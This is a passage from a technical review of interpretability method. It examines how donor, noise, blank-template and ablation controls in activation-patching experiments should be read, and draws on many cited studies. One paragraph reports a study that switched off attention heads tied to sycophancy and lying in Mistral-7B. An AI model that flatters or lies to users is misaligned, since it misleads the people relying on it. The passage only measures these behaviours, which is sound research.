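| Individual neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points | 3.9% | 4.5% |

For most tasks, removing the task's circuit of heads and blocks did more harm than removing random components of the same kinds. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm as removing the task's own. This is similar to a matched source that outperforms random sources but not cross-family ones. A circuit's importance to a family therefore does not show that the family has a dedicated circuit.

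The overlap between circuits explains much of the result. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, which probably perform operations that every task needs. A small gap could also arise if removing these blocks disabled the model so thoroughly that removing any of the circuits did equal harm. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they used average activations instead of zeros, which makes this explanation less likely.

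Individual neurons look much more specialised, but different examples of the same task share very few of them, so they don't form one circuit for the family either. The same models therefore appear to have general or specialised circuits depending on the unit studied, and two tasks that share an MLP block may still use different neurons within it.

Addition was an exception. Removing the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Dedicated components are therefore possible, but a comparison with random components can't identify them. Li and Subramani also point out that shared components may be a strength, because a model that reuses general operations might handle new problems better.

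### Four other inferences that mixed patterns do not support

Poor results from cross-family donors do not prove that a model has different mechanisms for different families. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where that conclusion would be wrong. To find the month six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does the addition with the same 28 neurons that it uses for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the researchers moved the relevant part of the model's state from "6 + 8 =" into other questions about months, the model often answered "February", at about the same rate as it normally answers month questions correctly.

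If the experimenter recorded only whether the month question kept its own answer, the sum would look like a harmful cross-family donor, even though it does harm by supplying a different number to the same mechanism. A donor's failure therefore doesn't imply a different mechanism. This example isn't the mixed pattern itself, because a month question with a different total would also do harm. Structural differences are no more reliable as evidence of a different mechanism, as the phantom specialization found by Bayat Makou and colleagues illustrates.

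A component can matter more than random components without computing anything specific to the instance. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons that affected how Qwen3-0.6B answered two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing these neurons reduced the model's preference for the correct option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The selected neurons' values had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed from their average on other questions by only 0.12. The model relied on a nearly constant signal, and Yavuz found no evidence that the signal contained information about the particular question.

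Even if the matched source outscores every donor, that doesn't show that reasoning happens at the tested location. In He and Wu's relaying networks, replacing the message with one from another input always changed the answer, yet the receiving module only passed on what the sender had already computed.

A state can contain information about the instance even when same-family donors tie with same-instance donors. The questions "What month is one month after February?" and "What month is twelve months after March?" both have the answer March, so swapping their states should not change the output. However, their totals differ (2 + 1 = 3 and 3 + 12 = 15), and Feucht and colleagues found that the model's state still distinguishes such totals. When they inserted states from month questions into ordinary sums, the model tended to output the total, so the states from these two questions would lead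 to different outputs.

A tie can also depend on which recipients the experimenter tested. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) constructed a small network in which an edit to the internal state has no effect when one value in the context is below 0.75, but reverses the output when that value is between 0.75 and 1. A test limited to low values would have missed the effect.

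The last of these inferences is that the computation takes place in the component the experimenter swapped. Yavuz tested it with questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The donor was the first-step question, whose answer is France. Copying the values of 12 selected neurons from the donor made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three small models. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference, so neither was the unique location of the effect. Yavuz measured preference by the model's scores for the two answers and did not check the separate subsets by generating text.

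Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that replacing part of a state can even activate a normally dormant pathway, which changes the output as if a feature had changed. He and Wu's models with two connections raise a related difficulty, although both of their routes were in use. Restoring the receiver's queries undid almost all the changes from a swap through either connection, which showed where the model read the information but not which connection had carried it.

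### The case for coarse claims

Defenders of donor scores can reply that a claim doesn't need to describe a mechanism to be true. Someone can know that a program's output depends only on the sum of a list of numbers without knowing the order in which the program adds them. A donor experiment can support this kind of claim, and the counterexamples above don't refute it.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) provides a theory for this reply. It defines an abstraction of a system as a simpler model that ignores some details but still predicts the effects of a specified set of interventions. In one example, a neural network receives two pairs of inputs and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal items or both contain different ones. A correct abstraction has just two intermediate variables, which represent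 whether each pair is equal. It is correct even though the network has another hidden layer with four units that correspond to nothing in the abstraction.

The philosopher Woodward (2018) calls a similar idea conditional irrelevance. Once the higher-level quantities are fixed, further detail about the lower level makes no difference to the outcome. In Woodward's example from physics, the equations of fluid flow would fail if the forces that hold molecules together were different enough, but someone using the equations doesn't need a theory of those forces.

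This reply preserves much of what the experiments showed. In Quirke's experiment, the leading head still matters for time questions, and it makes its contribution while the model reads the question. The model needs Yavuz's 12 neurons to be active but doesn't need their values from the current question. Both claims could help someone predict the effect of removing or replacing these components.

The reply is weaker when researchers search for a way to match a network's states to the variables in their hypothesis. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a flexible enough match can make any network fit any algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise that the choice of permitted matches matters, and most research allows only linear ones. Researchers can swap complete states without such a match, but they need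 one to support a claim about what those states represent.

A coarse claim can also predict the results of some interventions but not others. He and Wu compared two models that differed only in training data. The claim that the answer depends on the message is true of both, and it correctly predicts that both will fail without the workspace, but it doesn't predict how either will respond to changed facts. When He and Wu changed the sending module's records, the relaying model's answer followed the change in 1,168 of 1,171 cases, and the recombining model's never did. When they changed the receiving module's records instead, the relaying model's answer never followed, and the recombining model's did in all 1,171 cases. Calling either module's processing specialised is a claim about differences of this kind, which the ordinary donor score could not reveal because it was 100% for both models.

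## What cross-family and random sources change besides the content

A donor can lower the score because it lacks something the recipient needs or because it introduces something disruptive. Only the first kind of drop is evidence of what the component normally carries, so anyone using donor scores to measure that has to rule out disruption.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the two effects deletion and spoofing. Spoofing can make the model treat its input as a different input. It can also contradict what the rest of the model has computed, producing combinations of states that never arose in training.

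To estimate deletion, they replace a component's output with one constant for every input, and choose the constant that does the least harm. The constant carries no information about which input the model is processing, so it deletes as much as any donor chosen independently of the recipient. Any further harm from such a donor must be spoofing:

loss from donor = loss from best constant + extra loss from spoofing

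They tested this in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end in "John". For the median component, replacing the activation with the best constant caused 17.7% of the loss caused by replacing it with an activation from another sentence. On this estimate, spoofing accounted for more than four-fifths of the damage from the other sentence's activation, even though the donors came from the same task. The median covers every attention head and MLP block, and many of these probably matter little for the task, so spoofing's share could be lower for the important ones.

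### Size, position and template

Donors differ in how far they move the recipient's state. For a donor state h(d) and a recipient state h(r), the displacement is δ = h(d) − h(r). If states from another family lie farther from h(r), they may do more harm simply because the change is larger.

Inserted vectors of the same length can still move the state by different distances. Two vectors of length ‖h‖ with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) ‖h‖ apart, so a donor with a similarity of 0.95 moves the state by 0.32‖h‖. A random vector of the same length is almost at right angles to the original when there are thousands of dimensions, so it moves the state by about 1.41‖h‖, more than four times as far. A fairer noise control is h(r) + ‖δ‖u, where u is a random unit vector. *RouteVerify* scales its noise this way, separately at each position and layer.

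*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) distinguishes this from matching the total change over all positions, which can still concentrate the change on a few tokens. It excludes controls whose total size is off by more than 0.1% after rounding. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) uses 32 random directions for each real one, so that one unusual direction can't determine the result.

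Size can account for much of an apparent effect, but it doesn't always. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) switched off 24 attention heads in Mistral-7B that it links to both sycophancy and lying, and a score comparing two answers rose by 0.45. Switching off 24 random heads raised it by only 0.01, but random heads with equally large output weights raised it by 0.31. In Qwen3-8B, heads with equally large weights had almost no effect (−0.01, compared with −1.64 for the selected heads).

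Donor and recipient prompts can also differ in length. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, cuts the donor's states to the recipient's length and copies them over the positions that both prompts have. The recipient's tenth token receives the donor's tenth state, even if one token is a number and the other a full stop. If the donor is shorter, the end of the recipient's prompt keeps its own states, so a short donor may look less harmful only because it replaced less. Dropping unsuitable pairs is safer, provided every donor is compared on the same pairs. For this reason, *RouteVerify* kept 265 of 290 pairs for one comparison in the model Qwen3.6.

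The wording around the content matters too. Wessel kept the layout constant by giving the donor with different tokens the same number of examples as the matched donor. In Li and Janson's experiment, a donor that kept the recipient's sentence but changed the names did little more harm than the best constant. For the median component, the constant caused 88.9% as much loss as that donor. The donor had two advantages over an arbitrary sentence from the task. It shared the recipient's template, and it didn't point to a rival answer because none of its names appeared twice. A cross-family donor seldom has either advantage, because a different task usually needs different wording and has its own answer.

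### States the model never normally meets

A change of the right size can still produce a state that no input would. Setting a component to zero is a common example, and Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral.

*Close Enough is Nowhere Near* shows that changes of nearly the same size can have opposite effects. Qwen2.5-1.5B read a passage with the answer blanked out, then a question about it. With its own cache of this passage, it answered 18.0% of the questions correctly from the remaining text. Adding noise that left the cache at a cosine similarity of 0.995 to the original cut accuracy to 0.5%. Replacing the cache with the model's cache of the complete passage, which had a similarity of 0.9949 to the original, raised accuracy to 44.5%.

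The paper describes this as an 89-fold difference at matched similarity, but only the genuine cache contained the answer, so the noisy cache could hardly have scored above 18%. The fall from 18% to 0.5% is better evidence because it shows that a tiny change stopped the model from using the text it still had.

The paper's explanation is that tokens compete for attention. A head scores every key against a query and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, so a small change in the keys can alter which token gets most of the weight. Values don't affect these weights. Consistent with this, accuracy fell to 1.8% with noise in 5% of the key coordinates, compared with 17.5% with noise in 5% of the value coordinates. The experiment used one model and short factual questions, which may be unusually sensitive because the answer depends on finding a single phrase.

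The gap between noise and real donors also depends on how many layers the researchers replace. In the sweep described earlier, real keys from other passages did far less harm than noise when the researchers replaced only the first few layers. When they replaced all 28, accuracy was at most 0.5% with either source. Even the real keys formed an unnatural combination, because the researchers chose the closest match for each token separately, so neighbouring tokens could receive keys from different passages.

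Unnatural states can also make a swap succeed, through dormant pathways like the one Makelov and colleagues activated. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proposes a way to reduce these departures from normal states but has no general method for identifying the harmful ones. Without such a method, a researcher can't tell whether a successful swap reveals the model's normal mechanism, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out.

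Outperforming noise is the weakest result a matched source can give in a donor experiment. Noise lacks the recipient's content, its family's content, the usual format and values that are normal for the model, so any one of these alone could explain the difference.

### Noise is not always the most harmful source

Experimenters often treat noise as the bottom of the scale, but a real donor can do more harm than noise of the same size. The evidence comes from *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, which studied merged models. These combine the weight changes from two fine-tuned models in their common base. For one prompt at one layer, let h_AB be the merged model's state, h_A and h_B the states with only one set of changes, and h_0 the base model's state. The interference is whatever the two sets of changes produce together beyond the sum of their separate effects:

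I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h_0

Subtracting I from the merged state reduced a measure of interference in the output by about 19% on average. To test whether the prompt's own correction was necessary, the study replaced it with another prompt's correction, rescaled to the same length. Each prompt's donor was assigned by a fixed derangement within groups of prompts of similar length. Another control used a random direction with the same length as the recipient's own correction.

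In three training runs, the prompt's own correction lowered the interference measure by 0.016–0.030. The published differences imply that another prompt's correction raised it by 0.010–0.016 and random noise raised it by 0.005–0.007. Larger doses of the other prompt's correction steadily increased the interference. The direction of that correction must matter, because neither size nor prompt length can explain why it did more harm than noise.

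The study also reports the cosine similarity between each control and the true correction, which is useful because a control that happens to point partly in the right direction should have part of the effect. However, the groups' prompts were matched only by length, so their wording could still differ. The outcome measured interference, not accuracy, and removing the interference did not repair merged models that had failed.

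### When a blank template beats every real donor

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues compared donors at several distances with a template that contained no task. Their 180 prompts cover nine families of Python problems, with two prompts for each problem (one might ask for a linear search and the other for a binary search).

Let L be the lowest layer in which the researchers replaced the prompt's cache, and W the number of tokens that the model generated first. For each donor and each L, they found the smallest W at which the model reached a fraction α of its normal pass rate:

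W*(L; α) = min{W : pass rate(L, W) ≥ α × normal pass rate}

A high W* means that the model must write a lot before it no longer needs its own prompt cache. The researchers trimmed the longer prompt so that the donor and recipient prompts had the same number of tokens. This controls for length and position but not for the size of the change.

These curves are for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the lower layers, donors from the same family had similar curves whether or not they required the recipient's algorithm. Donors from another family needed a higher W, and with α = 0.67 the gap widened to tens of tokens. But the blank template, which had the usual chat formatting and the letter "a" repeated in place of a task, had the lowest W*.

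Completions from Qwen3-4B suggest why. The recipient's task was to sort points by distance from the origin using merge sort. The researchers replaced the cache from layer 12 upwards after 15 tokens, when the model had already begun a function with the right name.

| Donor | Donor's task | What the model wrote | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, same algorithm | Sort colours by brightness with merge sort | Merge sort that compares brightness | 1 of 5 |
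| Same family, different algorithm | Sort email addresses by domain with bubble sort | Bubble sort that compares email domains | 1 of 5 |
| Different family | Calculate gaps between primes | A search for prime numbers | 0 of 5 |

(The different-algorithm donor is a different problem as well, both in this example and in the paper's definition.)

The model lacked information about points, but it was also following instructions from the donor. If scores depended on distance from the recipient's task, the blank template would score lower than another merge-sort problem, because it has less in common with that task. It scores higher because it contains no competing task for the model to follow.

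The four grades assume that a donor becomes less useful as it becomes less similar. The blank template breaks this order because a donor's score depends both on what it lacks and on what it adds. With a blank template, an experimenter can separate the two:

matched − donor = (matched − blank) + (blank − donor)

The first difference measures how much losing the prompt's content hurts performance, and the second measures how much the donor's content hurts it further. The second difference was positive in every grade because the blank template outperformed every real donor here.

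A donor from another sorting problem may do less harm than one from a prime-number problem because it supplies useful information about sorting, or only because its instructions conflict less with the sorting function the model has begun to write. The scores fit both explanations, so the gap between families doesn't show that the lower layers supply family information the model needs.

The template isn't perfectly neutral either. A long row of "a"s is an unusual prompt, and the study didn't test whether the role markers, the length or some other feature of the template mattered. The results also depend on the scoring. In another example, the model had to sort file sizes with merge sort. After receiving the blank cache, it called Python's built-in sorting function instead, and the program still passed all five tests. Donors with a different algorithm also did much more damage when the score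 required the right algorithm, because the model often wrote a working program with the donor's algorithm. The similarity between the two same-family donors may therefore not hold for every score.

### A wrong input compared with a missing one

*Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* tests rival content in the prompt rather than in the hidden states. A model had to complete a design program, given the first 40% of it and a header naming geometric features, such as "circle" or "thin". The score was the share of intended features that appeared in the resulting solid object, or zero if the program didn't run. The wrong headers were real headers from other programs, so their format was normal.

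| Model | Header at test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Correct | 0.523 |
| Standard | Wrong | 0.325 |
| Standard | Removed | 0.243 |
| Never trained with headers | None | 0.406 |
| Trained with mismatched headers | Correct | 0.343 |
| Trained with mismatched headers | Wrong | 0.340 |

The standard model did worse with a wrong header than a model that had never learned to use headers. The gap was 0.058 (95% interval 0.026–0.089) after averaging over programs with identical prompts. Removing the header from the standard model did even more harm than giving it a wrong one, but that model was always given a header in training, so a missing header was itself an unfamiliar input. Experiments that use zeros to represent missing information in a hidden state have the same problem.

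The model trained with mismatched headers scored almost the same with right and wrong headers. Wrong headers therefore don't lower the score of every model that has seen such headers, and the standard model's sensitivity to them depends on the link it learned between headers and programs. We can't tell from this comparison whether the standard model follows the wrong header or is confused by the mismatch, because both would require it to have learned that link.

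The shapes are more informative. Among programs that ran, the standard model produced an unintended polygon, thin shape or tall shape 41–62 percentage points more often when the wrong header named it. For the control model, the differences ranged from −3 to +5 points. So the standard model was at least partly following the false instruction. Circles were an exception, probably because the first part of the program often determined whether it would contain one.

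The control has two limitations. Whichever header it received, the control model scored about 0.06 below the model that never saw headers, so mismatched training lowered performance in general. The study therefore uses the control to explain the standard model's sensitivity to wrong headers, but not why that model scores below the one trained without headers. About 9% of the mismatched training headers were also correct by chance, because two programs can have identical headers.

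### Shuffled states between two models

A shuffled donor is informative only if the matched state outperforms it. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried to pass hidden states from Pythia-160M to a larger language model, Pythia-410M. They trained a linear map to translate between the two models and inserted the translated states while the larger model answered multi-step questions. The translated states pointed in nearly the right direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

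| States inserted into the larger model | Outputs containing the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 8.84% |
| Its own | 8.84% |
| Translated | 0.25% |
| Translated, rescaled to the normal size | 0.76% |
| Translated, from the wrong questions | 0.52% |
| Random, at the normal size | 0% |
| Zeros | 0.25% |

The self-swap shows that the insertion procedure works. The translated vectors had an average length of 0.85, compared with about 68.7 for the model's own, but correcting their length recovered only half a percentage point, so length explains little of the failure.

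Zhang and Xin also conclude that "sample identity" carries the remaining signal, because the shuffled states, which came from the wrong questions, were as destructive as states from the right ones. This doesn't follow, because if it mattered which question a state came from, the right states should have done better. The rescaled states led to about three correct answers per run of 396 questions, and the shuffled states to about two in 383, so there is no evidence of a difference.

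The scores also don't rule out that the translated states contain information about their question. Replacement damaged the model so badly that it could answer almost no questions, whatever the states contained. A milder intervention, which mixed in 30% of the translated state, left accuracy at 4.88%. Repeating it with shuffled states would be a better test, because the score would have room to rise or fall. The larger model also had the full question in its prompt, so even a perfect translation might have added little.

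### Controls that separate missing content from disruption

Suppose a model solves 80% of sorting problems with its own cache and 30% with a cache from prime-number problems. These controls would show what caused the 50-point drop.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Self-swap | Whether the procedure itself does harm |
| Blank template of the same length | The cost of losing the prompt's content |
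| Generic sorting request with no details | Whether information about the family helps |
| Prime-number donors with different layouts | The effect of the template |
| Random directions, scaled to the donor's displacement at each position and layer | The harm from an arbitrary change of that size |
| Donors with the same answer as the recipient, and donors with a different one | The effect of a rival answer |

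If the blank template scores 75%, losing the content lowers the score by only 5 points, and something the donor adds causes the other 45-point drop. If the template scores 30%, missing content is enough to explain the whole loss. If a generic sorting request scored higher than the blank template, that would be evidence that information about sorting is useful, since neither contains another problem's details.

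The experimenter should also check the outputs for the donor's content, as with the programs that searched for primes. Many tasks, unlike sorting programs, have a short answer to match. *Which Differences Matter?* (2026) includes donors that share the recipient's answer but not its rule, and others that share its rule. If a donor with the same answer does no harm but one with a different answer does, the harm probably comes from a rival answer. Even then, swapping the whole state can't isolate one feature because, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) notes, the swap may transfer content, context and the stage of the computation together.

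When no blank template is available for a component, the experimenter can use Li and Janson's method twice, fitting one constant to sorting problems and another to all the families together. Only the first constant can be tailored to what sorting problems share. The difference between the two constants' losses on sorting problems therefore estimates how much information about the family reduces the loss, without introducing another problem's instructions.

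Experiments that insert a state to repair a failure need the opposite check, because any disturbance might repair it. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) tries to correct a false answer by inserting a state from a correct run on the same prompt. As controls, it uses a state from a correct run on another prompt and one from a different false run on the same prompt. If the false run's state repairs the answer just as often, the repair doesn't depend on correct content.

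## How the choice of families shapes the result

An experimenter decides which donors count as same-family, but the model may not group its inputs the same way. Suppose the recipient is "What is 47 + 38?", whose answer is 85. Each donor below shares one feature with it and differs in the other three.

| Grouping | Same-family donor | Shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Add 12 and 5 | Addition |
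| Template | What is 90 − 20? | The wording |
| Answer | Subtract 4 from 89 | The answer, 85 |
| Difficulty | Subtract 27 from 62 | A digit to carry or borrow |

If a component stores the finished answer, only "Subtract 4 from 89" will work as well as the matched source. If it stores the operation, only "Add 12 and 5" will work as well. An experimenter who has tried only one grouping can't tell whether the result depends more on the component or on the grouping. Researchers who infer a shared computation when a same-family donor works as well as the matched source assume that the model uses the family as a category, but sceptics reply that the family may only be the experimenter's label.

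### How to score 95% without telling family members apart

Research on brain scans offers a way to calculate how much can be achieved with a family label alone. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined methods that reconstruct the picture a person is looking at. These methods translate brain activity into numerical image features, which an image generator turns into a picture.

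A common way to score the translation is to compare the predicted features with those of two images, the one the person saw and another chosen at random from the test set. The prediction succeeds if it is closer to the image the person saw, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

Suppose the test set contains k equally large categories, and the prediction carries the category but nothing about the particular image. The other image belongs to the same category with probability 1/k, and the prediction is then right half the time. With probability 1 − 1/k it belongs to a different category, and the prediction is right at some rate q. Overall,

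accuracy = q(1 − 1/k) + 0.5/k

If the prediction always separates different categories, q is 1. Accuracy is then 75% with two categories, 90% with five and 95% with ten, even though the prediction doesn't distinguish between images in the same category.

In the Natural Scene Dataset, a large collection of brain scans, Shirakawa and colleagues found only about 40 clusters of images, each of which could be described in a word, such as "giraffe" or "tennis". If the 40 clusters were equal in size, a method that always identified the correct cluster but nothing else about the image would score 98.75%.

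In a much harder version of the test, a prediction succeeded only if its features were closer to those of the correct image than to those of any of 8,859 training images. The success rate was nearly zero for features from CLIP, a model that links images with text. The test was severe because the training set contained images very similar to the test images. But it wasn't impossible, since features from an image-recognition network had moderate success.

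The researchers also removed one cluster at a time from the training data and tested the method on images from that cluster. It often failed to identify the right cluster even once, but its pairwise accuracy often stayed above 50%. A prediction can miss the skiing cluster and still be closer to skiing than to giraffes. A q above one half therefore shows only that the prediction contains something that differs between categories, not necessarily the category itself.

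In *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) accept this criticism of pairwise scores. They propose measuring how much a reconstruction depends on the brain signal by comparing it with a control from the same category, but they have not yet validated the measure. Their control has the same purpose as a same-family donor.

### What carries over to donor controls

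A donor experiment can use the same kind of score. For each recipient, the experimenter draws another real input at random and checks whether the matched state gives a better result than that input's state, counting a tie as half a win. If the swapped part carries only information about the family, the same formula applies. In a dataset with ten families, the matched source could then score 95% against random real inputs without carrying any information specific to the instance.

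A score above this ceiling does show something about differences within families. Let A be the overall win rate and w the win rate against same-family donors. Then A = w/k + q(1 − 1/k), and because q can't exceed 1,

w ≥ 1 − k(1 − A)

With five families and an overall win rate of 93%, the within-family win rate w must be at least 65%. An overall win rate of 85% is ambiguous, because it could come from 85% both within and across families, or from 94% against other families and 50% within the family, which is no advantage.

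The ceiling depends on the sizes of the families as well as their number. When the sizes are unequal, the probability that two random inputs share a family replaces 1/k. If one family makes up 70% of the data and three others make up 10% each, this probability is 0.52 and the ceiling falls to 74%, which is lower than the ceiling for two equal families.

Other parts of the argument don't apply to most donor studies, which report average accuracy rather than the share of pairs won, so 50% has no special meaning for them. With k families, if same-family donors match the recipient's own score m and cross-family donors score c, the gap between the matched source and random real inputs is (m − c)(1 − 1/k). A component with no family information has a gap of zero. The treatment of ties also matters, because many pairs will tie when the only outcomes are right and wrong. Counting ties as losses would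 lower the ceiling for ten families from 95% to 90%.

The scores also measure different things. A high score in brain decoding means that researchers can extract information from the signal, while a high score in a donor experiment means that the swapped state changes the model's output. Some of the information in a state may not affect the output.

Finally, k has to be the number of groups that the component distinguishes, which the experimenter doesn't know. Suppose there are five families, each with four templates, and the component carries only the template. It distinguishes 20 groups, so the matched source could win 97.5% of the time, well above the ceiling for five families. The component does distinguish templates within a family, but it doesn't distinguish two problems that share a template.

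### The same operation in a different format

Formats can matter more than operations in real models. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B five examples of a simple task, such as putting a word in capitals, followed by a new query. They replaced the hidden states in the examples with average states from prompts for another task. They counted a transfer when the model's answer was correct for the donor task but not for the original task.

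| Donor's task | Recipient's task | Same operation? | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals: "CAT" | Capitals with a full stop: "CAT." | Yes | 0% |
| Word length in digits: "5" | Word length in words: "five" | Yes | 0% |
| Repeat: "word word" | Repeat with a comma: "word, word" | Yes | 90% |
| Capitals: "CAT" | Repeat: "cat cat" | No | 96% |

Cheng and Zhang conclude that the states encode a template for the output rather than an abstract task, and that transfer requires compatible templates. They tried noise and states from a random source on four task pairs, and neither produced any transfer, so the high scores don't come from disturbance alone.

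When both tasks put words in capitals, the only change that can count as a transfer is the loss of the full stop. A score of 0% means that the model never adopted the donor's format, but it doesn't show that the operation failed to transfer. The model may have kept writing "CAT.", in which case the two prompts would be interchangeable and the donor would tie with the matched source in an experiment that measures harm. Or the swap may have ruined the answer. The share of recipients that kept their own correct answer would distinguish these possibilities.

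Grouping the prompts by operation would make the results puzzling, because a donor from another family produced its own answer in 96% of cases, while some same-family donors never did. Grouping by format helps only partly, because "CAT" and "cat cat" are different formats too. Transfer could also be one-sided. States from the capitals task always took over the number-doubling task, but the reverse swap never worked. No grouping into families can represent this asymmetry, because two tasks are either in the same family or not.

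Only seven of the 56 ordered pairs of the eight main tasks reached 50% transfer, and the average was 16.7%. An experimenter who grouped a few of these tasks into one family could have found almost any result, depending on which ones they chose.

### Circuits that follow the template

Studies that trace a separate circuit for every prompt suggest that models may use different circuits for the same task depending on its wording. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, used prompts such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", which should end in "Kelly". They varied the order of the names and used 15 wordings. They then grouped the prompts by how much their circuits overlapped, without using labels.

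In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two groups according to whether the receiver's name came first or second, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the wording. Two prompts that differ only in wording would therefore be more closely related in GPT-2 small than in Pythia-160M, even though the experimenter would give them the same label in both.

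Franco and colleagues also looked for the cause of the split in GPT-2. The same attention head copies the name to the output in both groups but receives different signals in each. When the receiver's name comes second, several earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, that cue can't work, and the model appears to use more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so the researchers treat the descriptions as suggestive.

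Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found an even sharper division when GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject. The templates fell into two groups, and prompts had similar circuits within each group but almost no connections in common across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks. Averaging over all the templates would give a circuit for the task that might not describe any of its prompts well.

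Training models to use few connections might have forced them to use the same circuit for every template. The overlap between templates did increase in these models, but in one comparison the overlap between different tasks increased by a similar amount. The models may just have been reusing the same parts for everything.

Both studies compare the structure of circuits, but circuits that look different can still work almost equally well on each other's inputs, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found with their circuits for rare and common words. Wu and colleagues infer that models use redundant algorithms for different templates, but small overlaps alone can't establish this. They do describe one failed transfer, in which a circuit they had identified on one prompt as encouraging plural verbs made the model favour singular verbs on another. This shows that a circuit can fail on a different prompt,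 but not how often that happens.

One proposal is to define a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit, so that the families depend on the model's circuits rather than the experimenter's judgment. But "different tasks use different circuits" would then be true by definition. Anyone using these families in a donor control would need to form them from one set of prompts and test them on another, preferably with swaps rather than another measure of overlap.

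A label that guides training doesn't always become a category for the model. Dai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions*, trained models to predict what happens when a simulated finger pushes an object. They paired recordings of objects with the same mass and encouraged the model to represent both recordings similarly. A linear probe then explained 53% of the variation in mass between objects and 31% of the variation in drag.

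When the paired objects had the same drag as well as the same mass, the figure for drag rose to 93%, but the figure for mass fell to 7%. "Same mass" was a correct label in both versions, yet the probe could barely recover mass from the second model. Swaps agreed with the probes, since the first model's predictions followed a donor's mass more closely and the second model's followed its drag.

### Donors matched on features that should not matter

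If the families might be wrong, one remedy is to find a donor from outside the family that resembles the recipient in as many irrelevant ways as possible. *RouteVerify* does this for nine models that judge whether a step in a mathematical solution is correct. Each model has many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects which experts process each token.

Every problem has a correct solution and one with an error, and each version can act as the donor for the other. For the outside donor, the researchers chose from other problems with the same type of error, picking the one whose error was in the closest position. The main measure is how far a swap moves the model's preference towards the donor's label, "correct" or "incorrect".

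When the researchers replaced the router's scores in every layer throughout the step, outside donors had a larger effect than donors from the same problem in eight of the nine models. In GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, donors from the same problem changed 23% of the model's verdicts, outside donors changed 31%, and noise of the same size as the same-problem change altered 11%. When the researchers instead replaced the experts' combined output at the last token, they found no reliable difference between the two kinds of donor in any model. They note that this doesn't establish that the donors are equivalent.

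Higher scores for outside donors do not show that they carry more information about correctness. An outside donor has different numbers and a different argument, while two versions of the same problem have the same text up to the error. The measure also rises if a swap only makes the model less certain. If the model normally leans towards "correct" for the correct version and "incorrect" for the other, a swap that pushed both judgements towards neutral would count as moving each of them towards the donor's label.

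The researchers therefore made a second comparison, keeping the recipient fixed and using both versions of the same outside problem as donors. If the model uses the donor's correctness, the version with the error should push it further towards "incorrect". At a single layer, swapping the router's scores made no detectable difference of this kind in any of the nine models, whereas swapping the full hidden state made a detectable difference in eight of them. Even when swapped in every layer, the router's scores had a clear effect in only one model.

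Donors from different families when the experimenter swaps hidden states can thus be indistinguishable when the swap is of router scores. The two versions still differ in text as well as correctness. A further check, using donors with different wording but the same label, supported an effect beyond wording in six of the eight eligible models.

Dai and colleagues used close donors in a study of robots. Their model predicts the forces on a robot's arm from the current recording and a summary of an earlier one. The matched summary comes from a different recording of the same task. Their "hard" donors come from another task but resemble the recipient in their recorded action details or calibration. Because these donors share the robot's circumstances, outperforming them is better evidence that the matched summary contains information about the task.

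The hard donors raised the average prediction error from 0.3343 to 0.3369, a difference of 0.0026 (95% interval 0.0011–0.0043). In a separate set of tasks, shuffled donors raised it by 0.0097. This suggests that much of the advantage over shuffled donors came from shared circumstances. But the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty, so the ratio of the two increases isn't a reliable estimate of how much.

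A comparison model of nearly the same size showed a difference of only 0.0003 between matched and hard donors. Yet it predicted the arm's movements more accurately, with an error of 4.3 cm compared with 4.9 cm for the more sensitive model. A model can therefore respond more to the donor's family without performing the task better.

Close matching can also hide a real effect, because donors matched on a feature that the component uses will give the same result as the matched source. Matching on the type of error is sensible for a study of correctness, but it would hide a component that recognises types of error.

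### How redrawing a family changes the pattern

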